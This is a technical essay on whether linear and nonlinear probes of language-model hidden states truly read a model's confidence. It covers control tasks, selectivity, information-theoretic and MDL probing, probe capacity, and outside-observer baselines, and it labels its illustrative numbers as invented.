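Shuffling is still useful as a check on the evaluation. If researchers shuffle the labels across the whole dataset, repeat every step and still score above chance, some training questions may also be in the test set, or the researchers may have picked the best of many layers by its test score. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a study of correctness probes, chooses the layer with the best AUROC and reports that same score. Repeating that choice on shuffled labels shows how much of the result could be luck. One shuffle isn't enough, because a probe trained on noise can score above or below chance by accident.

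### A control task for confidence

A proper control needs something that appears in both the training and the test questions, as words recur across sentences. This could be a person, a topic, a relation such as "birthplace of", a question template or a position in a chain of reasoning.

In an example with invented numbers, a model answers five questions about each of 12,000 people and gets 60% of the answers right. Three questions about each person go into the training set and two into the test set. For the control task, the researchers randomly mark each person "right" with probability 0.6 and "wrong" otherwise, then give that mark to all five questions about the person, whatever the model answered. They train the same two probes on the real labels and on the random marks. In another run with the real labels, they put all five questions about a person in either the training set or the test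 set, so that the probes are tested only on new people.

| Probe (invented results) | AUROC, real labels | AUROC, control | Selectivity | AUROC, real labels, new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| Nonlinear | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.79 |

The nonlinear probe scores higher than the linear probe on people seen in training, but its score drops from 0.88 to 0.79 on new people, while the linear probe's drops by only 0.01. The control task shows that the nonlinear probe can memorize many people, and its larger drop suggests that it did. A control task would be pointless for the last column, because one person's random mark can't be used to predict another's.

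The example needs thousands of people because a linear probe with 4,097 adjustable values can in general reproduce any right-or-wrong marking of up to 4,097 distinct points. If there were only 40 topics and the hidden state showed the topic clearly, almost any probe could store 40 random marks. The control score would then be close to 1 and selectivity would be negative, even for a probe that had memorised nothing on the real task.

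When there are few topics or relations, researchers can shuffle the real labels within each of them instead. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model gets 80% of 500 questions about capitals right and 40% of 500 questions about birth years. Shuffling the labels separately for capitals and birth years keeps both percentages but hides which answers were right. A control probe can then learn only that capitals are easier, which gives it an AUROC of about 0.71. If the real probe has an AUROC of 0.85, its selectivity is 0.14, and about 60% of its advantage over guessing could come from recognising the kind of question.

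Researchers can also remove the recurring element instead of measuring its effect. *CG-Probes* (2026) trained probes to grade patients' queries, and noted that a probe could guess the grade from the topic, since queries about liver metastases are easy to tell from queries about parking. The paper therefore paired each query with a higher-graded one on the same topic, and kept each group of related topics entirely within the training, validation or evaluation set.

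*A Heckler in the Hidden State* applied a similar idea to correctness. Its models attempted each problem several times. In the follow-up experiments, the researchers centred the hidden states within each problem, which removes what all attempts at that problem share. They then measured how often the probe scored a successful attempt higher than a failed one at the same problem. A probe can't do well on this measure by recognising the problem. However, the measure also ignores real differences in difficulty between problems, which supply most of the signal in probes such as the one Xi and colleagues trained on trivia.

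### Positions in a chain of reasoning

The closest published experiment to such a control uses positions in a model's written reasoning. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B reason step by step through 9,120 questions from 25 tasks, and saved the hidden states at every token of the reasoning. They then gave the models each question again and told them to state only the answer. In this second run, they replaced the hidden state at the end of the prompt with a saved one, a technique called patching, and recorded whether the model now answered correctly.

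A linear probe learned to predict that outcome from the saved hidden state. On questions outside its training set, its average AUROC was 0.836 for Llama and 0.796 for Qwen.

Earlier hidden states lead to a correct answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore do fairly well by estimating a hidden state's position in the reasoning, without reading anything about the solution. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two kinds of control probe to measure this.

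In the "origin" control, all hidden states at the same position share one random label. The 50th token of every chain in a task might be labelled a success and the 51st a failure. Because positions recur in every chain, a probe can memorise each position's label and apply it to new questions, just as Hewitt and Liang's probes could with words. In the "within-position" control, the researchers shuffled the real labels among the hidden states at each position. This keeps each position's true success rate but randomises which questions are labelled successes there.

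| Model | AUROC, real labels | AUROC, origin control | Selectivity | AUROC, within-position control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.221 | 0.552 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.197 | 0.532 | 0.263 |

Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 combinations of model and task. It was only 0.042 for Qwen on causal judgement questions, where the probe's AUROC was 0.524, barely above chance.

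The controls can disagree. On a task about keeping track of three shuffled objects, Qwen's probe had an AUROC of 0.802, the origin control reached 0.711, and the within-position control reached only 0.532. The probe could therefore memorise positions, but the real success rates of those positions helped it little. The origin control alone would have overstated how much of the result memorised positions could explain.

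Mehrafarin and Konstas also tested each probe on the other 24 tasks. The average AUROC was 0.663 for Llama and 0.630 for Qwen, compared with 0.518 and 0.507 for the within-position control. They left the origin control out of this test because one task's random labels are unrelated to another's.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) preserved position differently, by swapping whole label sequences between inputs. In a task called Dyck, the control probes were right about 24% of the time, which is what position alone would give, while the real probes reached 100%. Memorised positions can't explain so large a gap.

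The reasoning study is a good model for a control, but it doesn't test confidence. Its label records whether a hidden state helps a second run succeed, which can happen even when the original reasoning ended in a wrong answer. Its controls also don't rule out the influence of question difficulty. If the second run succeeds from most positions on easy questions and from few on hard ones, a probe that separates easy questions from hard ones will have positive within-position selectivity. Shuffling the labels within each question would measure that influence, because every question would keep its own success rate.

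### Has anyone run one on a confidence probe?

No one seems to have published a control task for a probe trained on whether a model's own answers are correct. Such a task would give each recurring person, topic or template a fixed random label. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) probably comes closest. Its linear probes distinguish factual from hallucinated text in three models with an average AUROC of 0.952, and it includes a random-label diagnostic based on Hewitt and Liang's method. But its labels describe texts from existing datasets that the models read, not answers the models gave. A probe that recognises false text well may still fail to predict when the model's own answers will be wrong.

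Confidence probes need a control because recognising the person in a question can reveal a lot about whether the model will answer correctly. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that probes for information about the characters in a word don't need one, because recognising the token isn't enough to solve that task.

Even so, other results make pure memorisation unlikely. The probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues needed only 160 marked questions, too few to cover more than a small fraction of the people and places in a trivia dataset. Xi and colleagues trained a Qwen probe on TriviaQA, and it stayed calibrated on EntityQuestions without any labels from that dataset. Neither result shows how much memorisation adds when the training and test questions share names, as they often will when both come from the same dataset. A control task would measure this.

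### Objections to selectivity

Selectivity measures how much a probe could memorise, which may be more than it did memorise on the real task. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe got 71.2% on the control, but this doesn't mean that 71 of its 97 points on real tagging came from memory. With real labels, a rule that covers many words is easier to learn than a separate entry for each, and a probe may leave most of its capacity for memorising unused. Low selectivity therefore doesn't prove that a probe memorised the task, but it is a reason to test for this directly, such as by holding out all questions about certain people or cutting the training set to a few hundred examples. High selectivity is stronger evidence that the probe didn't memorise the task, because a probe that memorises badly when that is the only way to succeed probably isn't relying on memory when there is another way.

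Li and colleagues compared ordinary probes with a method that leaves GPT-2's weights unchanged and trains a prefix, a series of 200 vectors placed before the text, to make the model itself output each word's grammatical category. When GPT-2's weights were random, the linear probe tagged 38.8% of words correctly. The prefix method tagged 13.1% correctly, barely above the 12.6% from always choosing the most common category, so by this test the prefix learned almost nothing on its own.

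The control task gave the opposite result. On the trained GPT-2, the prefix method got 74.5% of the random labels right and the linear probe got 48.8%, so the prefix method was less selective (19.8 compared with 40.8). But on the random GPT-2, the prefix method's control accuracy was only 7.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that control accuracy depends on the network's representations as well as on the probe.

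This is a serious objection to treating selectivity as a property of the probe alone. GPT-2 can't contain a random assignment of categories made after its training, but it does contain the identity of each word, and the easier that identity is to read, the easier it is for a probe to memorise the assignment. The same would be true of names in a confidence control. If a probe is less selective at layer 10 than at layer 20, that may be because names are easier to read at layer 10. Comparing two probes on the same hidden states is safer.

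There is also no natural threshold for good selectivity. *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (Starace, Papakostas and colleagues, 2023) used a nonlinear probe on the language model RoBERTa and got 96% on tagging and 63% on the control. Its selectivity of 33 is better than that of Hewitt and Liang's linear probe on ELMo's first layer, and far better than that of their nonlinear probes. But the two studies used different models, sentences and numbers of categories (17 for Starace and colleagues, 45 for Hewitt and Liang). Starace and colleagues also stopped training on the control after as many steps as the real task had taken, and the probe might have memorised more with longer training.

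For confidence, the main limitation is that high selectivity is evidence against case (c) but not against case (b), in which the probe computes its score from other features. The famous/obscure probe, which has an AUROC of 0.81, is an example of (b). Random marks assigned to individual names are unrelated to fame, so its control AUROC would be 0.5 and its selectivity 0.31, higher than either probe's in the invented experiment above. A probe that read an equally good confidence value already stored in the network would get the same figures.

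High selectivity does not establish that a representation encodes confidence, although Barez and colleagues treat it as a sign of genuine encoding. When discussing complex probes, they distinguish a property that is "computable from" a representation from one that is "encoded in" it. The famous/obscure probe shows that even a very simple, highly selective probe can detect a property that is only computable from the representation.

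Hewitt and Liang may have seen a probe compute its own answer. Their nonlinear probe often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun instead of a singular one. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. They suggest that the nonlinear probe detected a sign of the plural and a sign of a proper noun separately and combined them. If they are right, ELMo's hidden state contained both signs, but the probe produced the wrong category by combining them.

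## Does using a simple probe settle the matter?

Mistakes like the one with "Systems" are one reason why many researchers prefer linear probes. A probe that can only multiply and add seems to have little room to work out an answer of its own. Applied to confidence, the argument runs as follows:

1. A linear probe can do very little computing.
2. Linear probes predict well whether a model's answers are correct.
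3. So the network must have done the computing, and the probe only reads the result.

Kale reasons similarly, taking the success of linear probes as a sign that the hidden states already hold confidence-related information in a form that a weighted sum can pick up. A linear probe's success does reveal something about how the network arranges its information. But the argument wrongly treats a linear probe as weak and a weighted sum as if it computed nothing.

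### Why more powerful probes might be better

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes altogether. They treat probing as a way to measure mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a correctness label Y and a hidden state h, it is

I(Y; h) = H(Y) − H(Y | h)

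where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(Y | h) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows h. If a model gets 60% of its answers right, H(Y) is 0.971 bits.

The network computes h from the question S by a fixed procedure. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, then gives

I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; S)

because processing can lose information about Y but can't add any. Pimentel and colleagues argue that the network doesn't lose any either. Two different sentences will almost never produce exactly the same vectors, so in principle one could work back from the vectors to the sentence. The vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about any label as the sentence does.

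That argument was about grammar, but it also applies to confidence. When a question's wording determines whether the model's answer is labeled correct, the hidden states of all the question's tokens together contain the full 0.971 bits of information about correctness, in the first layer as well as the last. Even when the model samples its answers at random, the question and answer together determine the label, so the same holds if the probe reads the hidden states after the answer. Finding information about correctness in the hidden states is therefore not a discovery.

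On this view, a probe only provides a lower limit on the information:

I(Y; h) ≥ H(Y) − H_q(Y | h)

Here H_q(Y | h) is the probe's average loss in bits. The famous/obscure probe has a loss of 0.675 bits, so the hidden state it reads must contain at least 0.296 bits about correctness. If a nonlinear probe reduced the loss to 0.5 bits, that minimum would rise to 0.471. A more accurate probe always gives a better estimate, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend the most accurate one available, however complex. They see no difference between a probe learning a task and a representation encoding it. As for "Systems", they reply that the nonlinear probe was more accurate overall, so the linear one misrepresented the network more often.

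Their own experiments showed how far real probes are from perfect ones. In 11 languages, they compared BERT's hidden states with fastText vectors, which represent each word without its context. For each estimate, they trained 50 networks and kept the best. For English parts of speech, 0.23 of 3.61 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. But in Basque, 0.36 bits remained with BERT and 0.29 with fastText, and BERT did worse than fastText in six of the 11 languages. In theory this can't happen, because BERT's hidden states also identify the word. The networks had failed to extract everything from their training data.

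Pimentel and colleagues concluded that a perfect probe would reveal something about language but nothing about the representation, and that future work should study how easily a probe can extract information. Similarly, a perfect confidence probe would show how far the text of a question determines a model's errors, whether or not the model itself estimates them.

### Measuring how easy extraction is

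Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to whoever has to use it. They take a class V of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes, and measure the lowest average loss that any member of the class can reach:

H_V(Y | h) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(Y | h)

I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h)

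H_V(Y) is the lowest loss a predictor in V can achieve without access to h. If V contains every possible predictor, this usable information equals mutual information. If V is smaller, processing h can increase the usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains the same information as the original text, but a reader who can't break the code can use that information only after the message is decrypted.

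Suppose a model answers correctly if exactly one of two features is present, as in the earlier case of a famous name and an obscure topic, and all four combinations are equally common. If the hidden state stores only the two features, it completely determines whether the answer is correct, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But no weighted sum of the features does better than a constant score of 0.5, so the usable information for a linear probe is 0. If a later layer computes whether exactly one feature is present and stores the result as a number, the usable information rises to 1 bit. If a linear probe fails on the earlier layer but succeeds on the later one, that is good evidence that the network did some computing between them.

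Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease by the effort a probe needs. They imagine that Alice has the hidden states and labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. In the online version, she sends the first block without any help from a probe. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to compress the next block, and repeat. For K possible labels and a first block of t₁ examples, the total is

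L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block of labels | hidden states, probe trained on all earlier blocks)

Right-or-wrong labels have K = 2, so each label in the first block takes one bit to encode. The invented figures below compare probes on two layers of the same network.

| Labels already sent | Labels in next block | Bits per label, layer A | Bits per label, layer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
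| 100 | 100 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 800 | 800 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| **Total bits** | | **1,122** | **1,290** |

The two probes end up almost equally good, but the one on layer B needs far more labels to get there, and its longer code reflects this. Voita and Titov also use a variational version, in which Alice sends the probe itself:

L = KL(β‖α) − average over β of Σ log₂ p(label | hidden state)

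The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the probe's weights. It measures how far their fitted distribution β is from a distribution α that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand. A complicated probe therefore shortens the total description only if it saves more bits on the labels than its weights require.

They tested both versions on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its random-label control. On ELMo's basic word vectors, a probe with two hidden layers got 96.3% of the random labels right and 93.7% of the real ones, so judged by accuracy alone, the random labels looked better encoded. The online code was 302 kilobits long for the random labels and 173 for the real ones. On the first layer above the word vectors, it was 515 kilobits for the random labels and 96 for the real ones. The variational method also removes units that the probe doesn't need. On that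 layer, it cut the two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real task, but only to 272 and 260 for the random one.

Ease of extraction also depends on the number of labelled examples. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, revised the earlier argument to account for this. They measure the information that a learner can extract after a given number of examples, and prove that the data-processing inequality no longer applies. The measured information can even be negative. With very few examples, a learner given BERT's hidden states predicted grammatical labels worse than one that ignored them, because it overfitted. With unlimited data, the measure approaches Xu and colleagues' usable information for that type of probe.

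Distinguishing how much information is present from how easily it can be extracted removes most of the disagreement about simple probes. Measuring how much is present would require the strongest possible probe, but the answer is mostly known in advance. To measure how easily it can be extracted, researchers need to state the type of probe and the number of labels. A linear probe is a reasonable choice because a network's layers also begin by taking weighted sums of the hidden state, so later layers could pick up whatever a linear probe can, though they may not.

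Even so, ease of extraction has the same limitation as selectivity. The famous/obscure probe would extract the same 0.296 bits, from the same number of labels, if the network had stored a confidence value instead of fame. A conditional form of usable information might help. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes it as the usable information a representation provides beyond some other variable. If a linear probe could extract nothing from a hidden state beyond the familiarity of the names in the question, we would have no reason to suppose that the state also held a confidence value.

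### How many labels a linear probe can fit

A linear probe can generally fit as many arbitrary labels as it has adjustable values, and a little algebra explains why. To fit d + 1 training examples exactly, a probe with d weights and a constant has to satisfy one equation for each:

w·h_i + b = target_i

The target could be 10 for a correct answer and −10 for a wrong one. Setting a target for each of d + 1 points gives d + 1 equations with d + 1 unknowns, which have a solution for any set of targets if the points are in general position. In two dimensions, this means that a straight line can separate three points into any two groups, as long as the points don't all lie on one line. This isn't true of four points. If they are the corners of a square, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other, which is why a linear probe failed in the example with two features.

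With 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can fit any labelling of 600 examples in general position, including one chosen by coin tosses, so a perfect score on the training data provides no information about the hidden states. The probe has 3,497 more unknowns than equations, so infinitely many sets of weights, with different directions, fit the examples perfectly. The training procedure and any penalty for large weights determine which set the researchers get.

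Simpler ways of finding the direction don't avoid the problem. Suppose 160 points each have 4,096 independent random coordinates, and half of the points are labeled "right". The difference between the two groups' averages will almost certainly separate them perfectly, because each point contributes to its own group's average, and in so many dimensions this small contribution outweighs the chance similarities between points. The same direction would have an AUROC of 0.5 on new points. Real hidden states vary less freely, but measuring how much this matters requires held-out questions.

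Researchers can also reduce the number of dimensions. Kale normally compresses each hidden state to 128 numbers, keeping the directions along which the training examples vary most. A linear probe on 128 numbers can fit any labelling of at most 129 points. If the labels are assigned by coin toss, it has a 50% chance of separating 258 points and almost no chance of separating 600.

For GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, Yang and colleagues trained probes that had more weights than there were training questions. They trained on 348 questions and tested on 198, and the hidden states had 4,096 numbers for Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B, and 2,880 for gpt-oss-20b. The constant column below, calculated from the other figures they report, shows the Brier score for always predicting the model's average accuracy on the test.

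| Model | Brier score, probe | Brier score, constant |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.107 | 0.125 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.157 | 0.128 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.146 | 0.127 |

For two of the three models, the probe did worse than a constant score that ignores the question. A Qwen probe trained on 7,473 trivia questions did better on GPQA (0.137) than the one trained on GPQA itself. Overfitting probably explains this, although the test questions came from a selected subset of GPQA and may differ from the training questions in other ways. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the probes were trained on 918 questions and did better than the constant score for all three models.

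Many linear probes generalise well even with more weights than training examples. But these probes were not too weak to learn anything else, so weakness can't explain why they succeed on new questions.

### A weighted sum is a computation

In another invented example, a hidden state stores three features along perpendicular directions: whether the name in a question is familiar, whether the model handles the topic well, and whether the question is short. Each feature is 1 if favourable and −1 if not, and all eight combinations are equally common. The model uses the features to choose its next words but never adds them together.

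A linear probe trained on correctness labels learns a weight of 1 for each feature and a constant of 0. Its scores match the model's accuracy on every kind of question.

| Favourable features | Share of questions | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1/8 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Two | 3/8 | 1 | 0.73 |
| One | 3/8 | −1 | 0.27 |
| None | 1/8 | −3 | 0.05 |

Each feature alone would give an AUROC of 0.67, while their sum gives 0.83 and is perfectly calibrated. The improvement comes from combining the features, which only the probe does.

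The sum was already in the hidden state in the sense that it is the hidden state's position along one direction, but the same is true of every other weighted sum. For example, familiarity plus twice the topic minus the length is also a position along some direction, and so is any weighted sum that estimates how long a person would need to look up the answer. A probe trained on lookup times would find a direction just as easily, because the labels determine which direction a probe finds.

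Recognising a familiar name is much harder than adding three numbers, and the network did the harder part. A successful linear probe is evidence that the network has already produced features that are useful for predicting its errors. However, the dispute is about whether the network turns these features into an estimate of its own reliability. That may only require a weighted sum of the features, which a linear probe can compute itself.

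Results on different kinds of question are consistent with this, though they don't prove it. Yang and colleagues trained linear probes for Olmo on trivia (TriviaQA), on school mathematics (GSM8K) and on both together. The table gives Brier scores, with the last row again calculated from their other figures.

| Probe trained on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.110 | 0.138 |
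| GSM8K | 0.292 | 0.036 |
| Both | 0.115 | 0.037 |
| (Constant score) | 0.191 | 0.041 |

Each probe trained on one dataset did worse than a constant prediction on the other, yet a single probe trained on both did almost as well on each as the specialised probes. A weighted sum of features would behave this way. If every trivia question needs about the same number of steps, training on trivia can't show how much weight the number of steps should get, but adding mathematics problems can. A single confidence variable in the network could also produce these results, although one might expect either dataset to be enough to find it. A probe trained only on trivia could miss the variable by relying on something that correlates with it only in trivia. Some of the failures may also come from the wrong scale rather than the wrong direction, since Brier scores penalise both.

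A linear probe is more informative when the label depends on an interaction that a weighted sum can't produce. Suppose length makes questions harder only when the name is unfamiliar. If a linear probe's scores reflect this, the hidden state must contain more than separate values for length and familiarity. Researchers would still need the comparison with an untrained network, because random layers can also create useful combinations.

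### Do nonlinear probes predict correctness better?

Kale compared four types of probe on the hidden states of five open models, with 600 training and 400 test examples in each domain. Two of the probes, logistic regression and ridge regression, are linear. Ridge regression fits the labels by minimising squared error and penalises large weights. The other two have one or two hidden layers. The table shows the ECE of probes that read the hidden state after the answer, averaged over the models.

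| Probe | Factual recall | Logic | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.104 | 0.153 | 0.224 |
| Ridge regression | 0.222 | 0.263 | 0.332 |
| One hidden layer | 0.331 | 0.451 | 0.481 |
| Two hidden layers | 0.392 | 0.401 | 0.478 |

Logistic regression was also the best calibrated before the answer, with an ECE of 0.156 on factual recall, compared with 0.354 and 0.401 for the nonlinear probes. Kale takes these results as a sign that confidence-related information is largely linear, and attributes the nonlinear probes' poor results to overfitting on the small training set.

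The comparison supports the practical choice of logistic regression, but it is weak evidence about the hidden states because it reports only calibration, not discrimination. Overfitted networks tend to produce extreme scores, which can greatly raise the ECE even when they rank the answers well. A constant score equal to the share of correct answers in training would probably have had a lower ECE than any probe in the table, because Kale kept that share the same in the training and test sets.

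On factual recall after the answer, the method of fitting matters about as much as whether the probe is linear. The two linear probes differ by 0.118, slightly more than the gap of 0.109 between ridge regression and the network with one hidden layer. Kale also acknowledges that richer nonlinear probes might recover more information.

Yang and colleagues also tried probes with two layers and found they performed no differently from linear ones. They report no figures for this comparison, but their training sets had up to 12,000 questions, so a shortage of labels is less likely to explain the result than in Kale's experiment. Their probes read the average of the hidden states from all layers at the last token of the question. Such a probe can add up features from different layers, so its score need not appear in any single layer.

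If nonlinear probes do no better than linear ones, a weighted sum probably captures nearly everything a nonlinear probe can learn from the available labels. That would be true if the network stored a single confidence value along one direction. It would also be true in the example with familiarity, topic and length, where the linear probe already assigns each kind of question its exact accuracy, so no other probe could improve on it.

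A clear advantage for nonlinear probes wouldn't settle the matter either. The probe might have computed an interaction between features that the network stores separately. Or the network might represent confidence itself, but in a form that a weighted sum can't extract, such as positions along a curve rather than a straight line.

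## Could an outside observer predict the errors just as well?

Suppose a probe on a language model's hidden states predicts the model's errors with an AUROC of 0.80, and a classifier given only the text of the questions also reaches 0.80. The classifier has learned from the correctness labels which questions the model tends to get wrong. The probe may have learned nothing more than that, so its confidence score need not come from anything private to the model.

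An outside observer here is a classifier trained on the same questions and correctness labels as the probe, but with a different input, such as the question's length, its text, or the hidden states of a second language model given the same question. A classifier trained on the second model's hidden states is called a peer probe, and one trained on the first model's own hidden states is called a self-probe.

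The observer does learn about the model, because the labels record which questions the model got right and wrong. After seeing the model fail on many questions about tennis, the observer can predict further failures without looking inside the model. With unlimited labels and computing power, the observer could match any probe that reads only the question, so the comparison tests what an observer can learn from a realistic number of examples.

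### Length and difficulty

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) reports an experiment in which Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote code for 444 programming tasks. Its first attempt passed the tests for 40% of the tasks. A linear probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code, predicted which attempts would pass with an AUROC of 0.881. A classifier given only the number of tokens in the prompt reached 0.657, and three nonlinear versions of it did no better.

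Di Cicco also removed prompt length from the hidden states, a step called residualising. For each of the 2,560 numbers in a hidden state, he fitted a straight line that predicts the number from prompt length, then subtracted the prediction. A probe trained on what was left reached 0.842, so prompt length explains little of the probe's success.

However, prompt length is a weak baseline, because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. The benchmark sorts its tasks into easy, medium and hard. If there were equal numbers of each, with pass rates of 80%, 35% and 5% (invented figures that also average 40%), an observer who knew only the difficulty level would have an AUROC of 0.85, about as good as the residualised probe. Di Cicco's comparison doesn't include difficulty or a classifier that reads the task, so it rules out prompt length but not much else.

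Question difficulty accounts for most of the signal in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026). The models answered questions in the three categories correctly 62%, 33% and 20% of the time. Across all questions, predictions from the hidden states were only 2.4 percentage points better than those of an outside observer who knew the category. On questions about obscure subjects, they were 2.5 points worse than those of the best outside observer. Results varied by 3 to 6 points from one test fold to the next, so neither difference means much.

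### Classifiers that read the text

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) used BERT as the outside observer. They trained the same kind of classifier on either a model's hidden states or BERT's representation of the text, to predict whether the model's step-by-step reasoning on mathematics problems would end in a correct answer. Half the answers in each dataset were correct, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The percentages below are for predictions made before the model wrote anything.

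| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B: BERT | Llama-3.1-8B: probe | Mistral-7B: BERT | Mistral-7B: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 53.5 | 60.0 | 60.1 | 64.7 |
| Olympiad | 69.1 | 76.4 | 68.8 | 71.8 |
| Cn-k12 (school exams) | 66.2 | 69.1 | 65.5 | 67.1 |

The probe did better in all six cases, by 1.6 to 7.3 points, but it didn't always stay ahead once the model had begun to reason. On Mistral's AQuA answers, BERT was slightly ahead when both classifiers were given 60% to 90% of the reasoning, though the probe was well ahead at the end.

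Afzal and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain information about intermediate calculations that BERT, limited to shallow features of the language, can't capture. The claim about BERT's limits is better supported than the claim about what the hidden states contain. BERT knows little mathematics, so it may just be bad at judging how hard a problem is. A better outside observer might predict the errors as well as the probe does, without any access to Llama's or Mistral's calculations.

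On trivia questions, a classifier built on a stronger text model predicted errors better than the probe did for five of the six models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested. The classifier was a logistic regression on OpenAI embeddings of the questions, which are lists of 3,072 numbers that represent a text's meaning. Both it and the probe had been trained on TriviaQA, the dataset the questions came from. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier's AUROC was 0.852 and the probe's was 0.804. The comparison was slightly uneven, because the probe used the simpler difference-of-averages method and might have improved with logistic regression.

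The order reversed when both classifiers were tested on new kinds of question without retraining. For all six models, the probe ranked answers better than the text classifier on questions about birth years and about which country a city is in. For Mistral 7B on the city questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.880, compared with 0.710 for the text classifier. On school mathematics, where the probe had failed, the text classifier was little use either.

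Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as confirmation that the hidden states contain a signal of the model's own competence that the question's meaning lacks. The result does show that the two classifiers learned different things from the labels, and that what the probe learned transferred better to new questions. But the probe could still be relying on something that any large language model represents in the same form across datasets, such as how well known a person or city is. Applying a peer probe to the same new questions would have tested this.

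Text classifiers can also do well on long reasoning. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) gave a classifier only eleven features of a model's written reasoning, including how often it checks or retracts a step, how long its sentences are and where the final answer appears. The classifier's AUROC was 0.78 for a model with 4 billion parameters and 0.77 for one with 8 billion, compared with 0.81 for a confidence probe on both. The probe's lead was statistically reliable, but smaller than the 0.05 minimum the researchers had set in advance for concluding that a probe uses information in the hidden states. Adding the probe's score to the eleven features improved the predictions, so the score contains some information that the features don't.

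### Shortcuts in the questions

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, explain why an observer can do so well without seeing inside the model. They describe three kinds of shortcut:

- Some questions have several right answers, but the answer key lists only one. If the key gives only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, another correct answer counts as wrong. A classifier can learn that questions of this kind usually get a "wrong" label.
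- Accuracy differs by subject. In one dataset, ParaRel, Llama-3-8B's accuracy was close to 0% in some subjects and close to 100% in others.
- Accuracy also depends on the form of the question. A model that guesses gets half of all two-option questions right and almost no open ones.

To measure the combined effect, they trained a classifier to predict Llama-3-8B's errors from question embeddings produced by sBERT, a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters. They then made the shortcuts harder to use, by removing two-option questions or by testing on subjects that didn't appear in training. The table gives AUROCs. The last column is for a score based on the probabilities Llama assigns to the first word of its answer when told to answer in one word.

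| Questions | Text encoder | Probe on Llama | One-word answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, original | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.692 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.575 | 0.703 | 0.731 |
| Mintaka, original | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.721 |
| Mintaka, open questions, new subjects | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.755 |
| Explain (long answers), original | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.629 |
| Explain, new subjects | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.623 |

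On the original ParaRel, the encoder scores within 0.06 of the probe. On new subjects, the encoder loses most of that success and the probe drops from 0.888 to 0.703, so much of the probe's original score also came from recognising the subject. The one-word probability doesn't drop, and on new subjects in ParaRel and Mintaka, this single number from the model's output ranks answers better than a probe with access to the whole hidden state.

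Seo and colleagues subtract the encoder's AUROC from the probe's and treat the remainder as the model's "self-awareness". They chose a tiny encoder because it stores very few facts, so its knowledge can't stand in for Llama's. But this also makes the remainder too large. Judging whether a question is obscure takes knowledge of the world, which the tiny encoder lacks and any large language model has. The subtraction therefore counts information that other large models could supply as Llama's self-awareness. AUROCs also aren't additive. An encoder at 0.826 leaves the probe less room for improvement than an encoder at 0.575, so the larger remainder on new subjects doesn't prove that the probe relied more on Llama's own state.

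In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the probes' success depends on which things a question names. They reduced each question to "This text discusses" and a list of its names and nouns, then trained probes on the models' hidden states for these lists. The probes had to predict whether the models would answer the original questions correctly. On TriviaQA, these probes kept 75% of the original probes' advantage over guessing. They kept about the same share on MATH, a set of competition problems, probably because words such as "eigenvalue" reveal the topic. On GSM1K, a set of school word problems, they kept none of it; words like "savings account" don't indicate how many steps a problem takes.

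### Two answers to the same question

An observer can use any difference between questions to predict errors, and researchers can't list and remove every difference. A cleaner method is to hold the question fixed, as *A Heckler in the Hidden State* did, and check whether a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one. The question's subject, length, difficulty and fame are then the same for both answers, as are any errors in the answer key. A score that depends only on the question is tied for the two answers, which counts as 50%, even if its AUROC over all answers is high.

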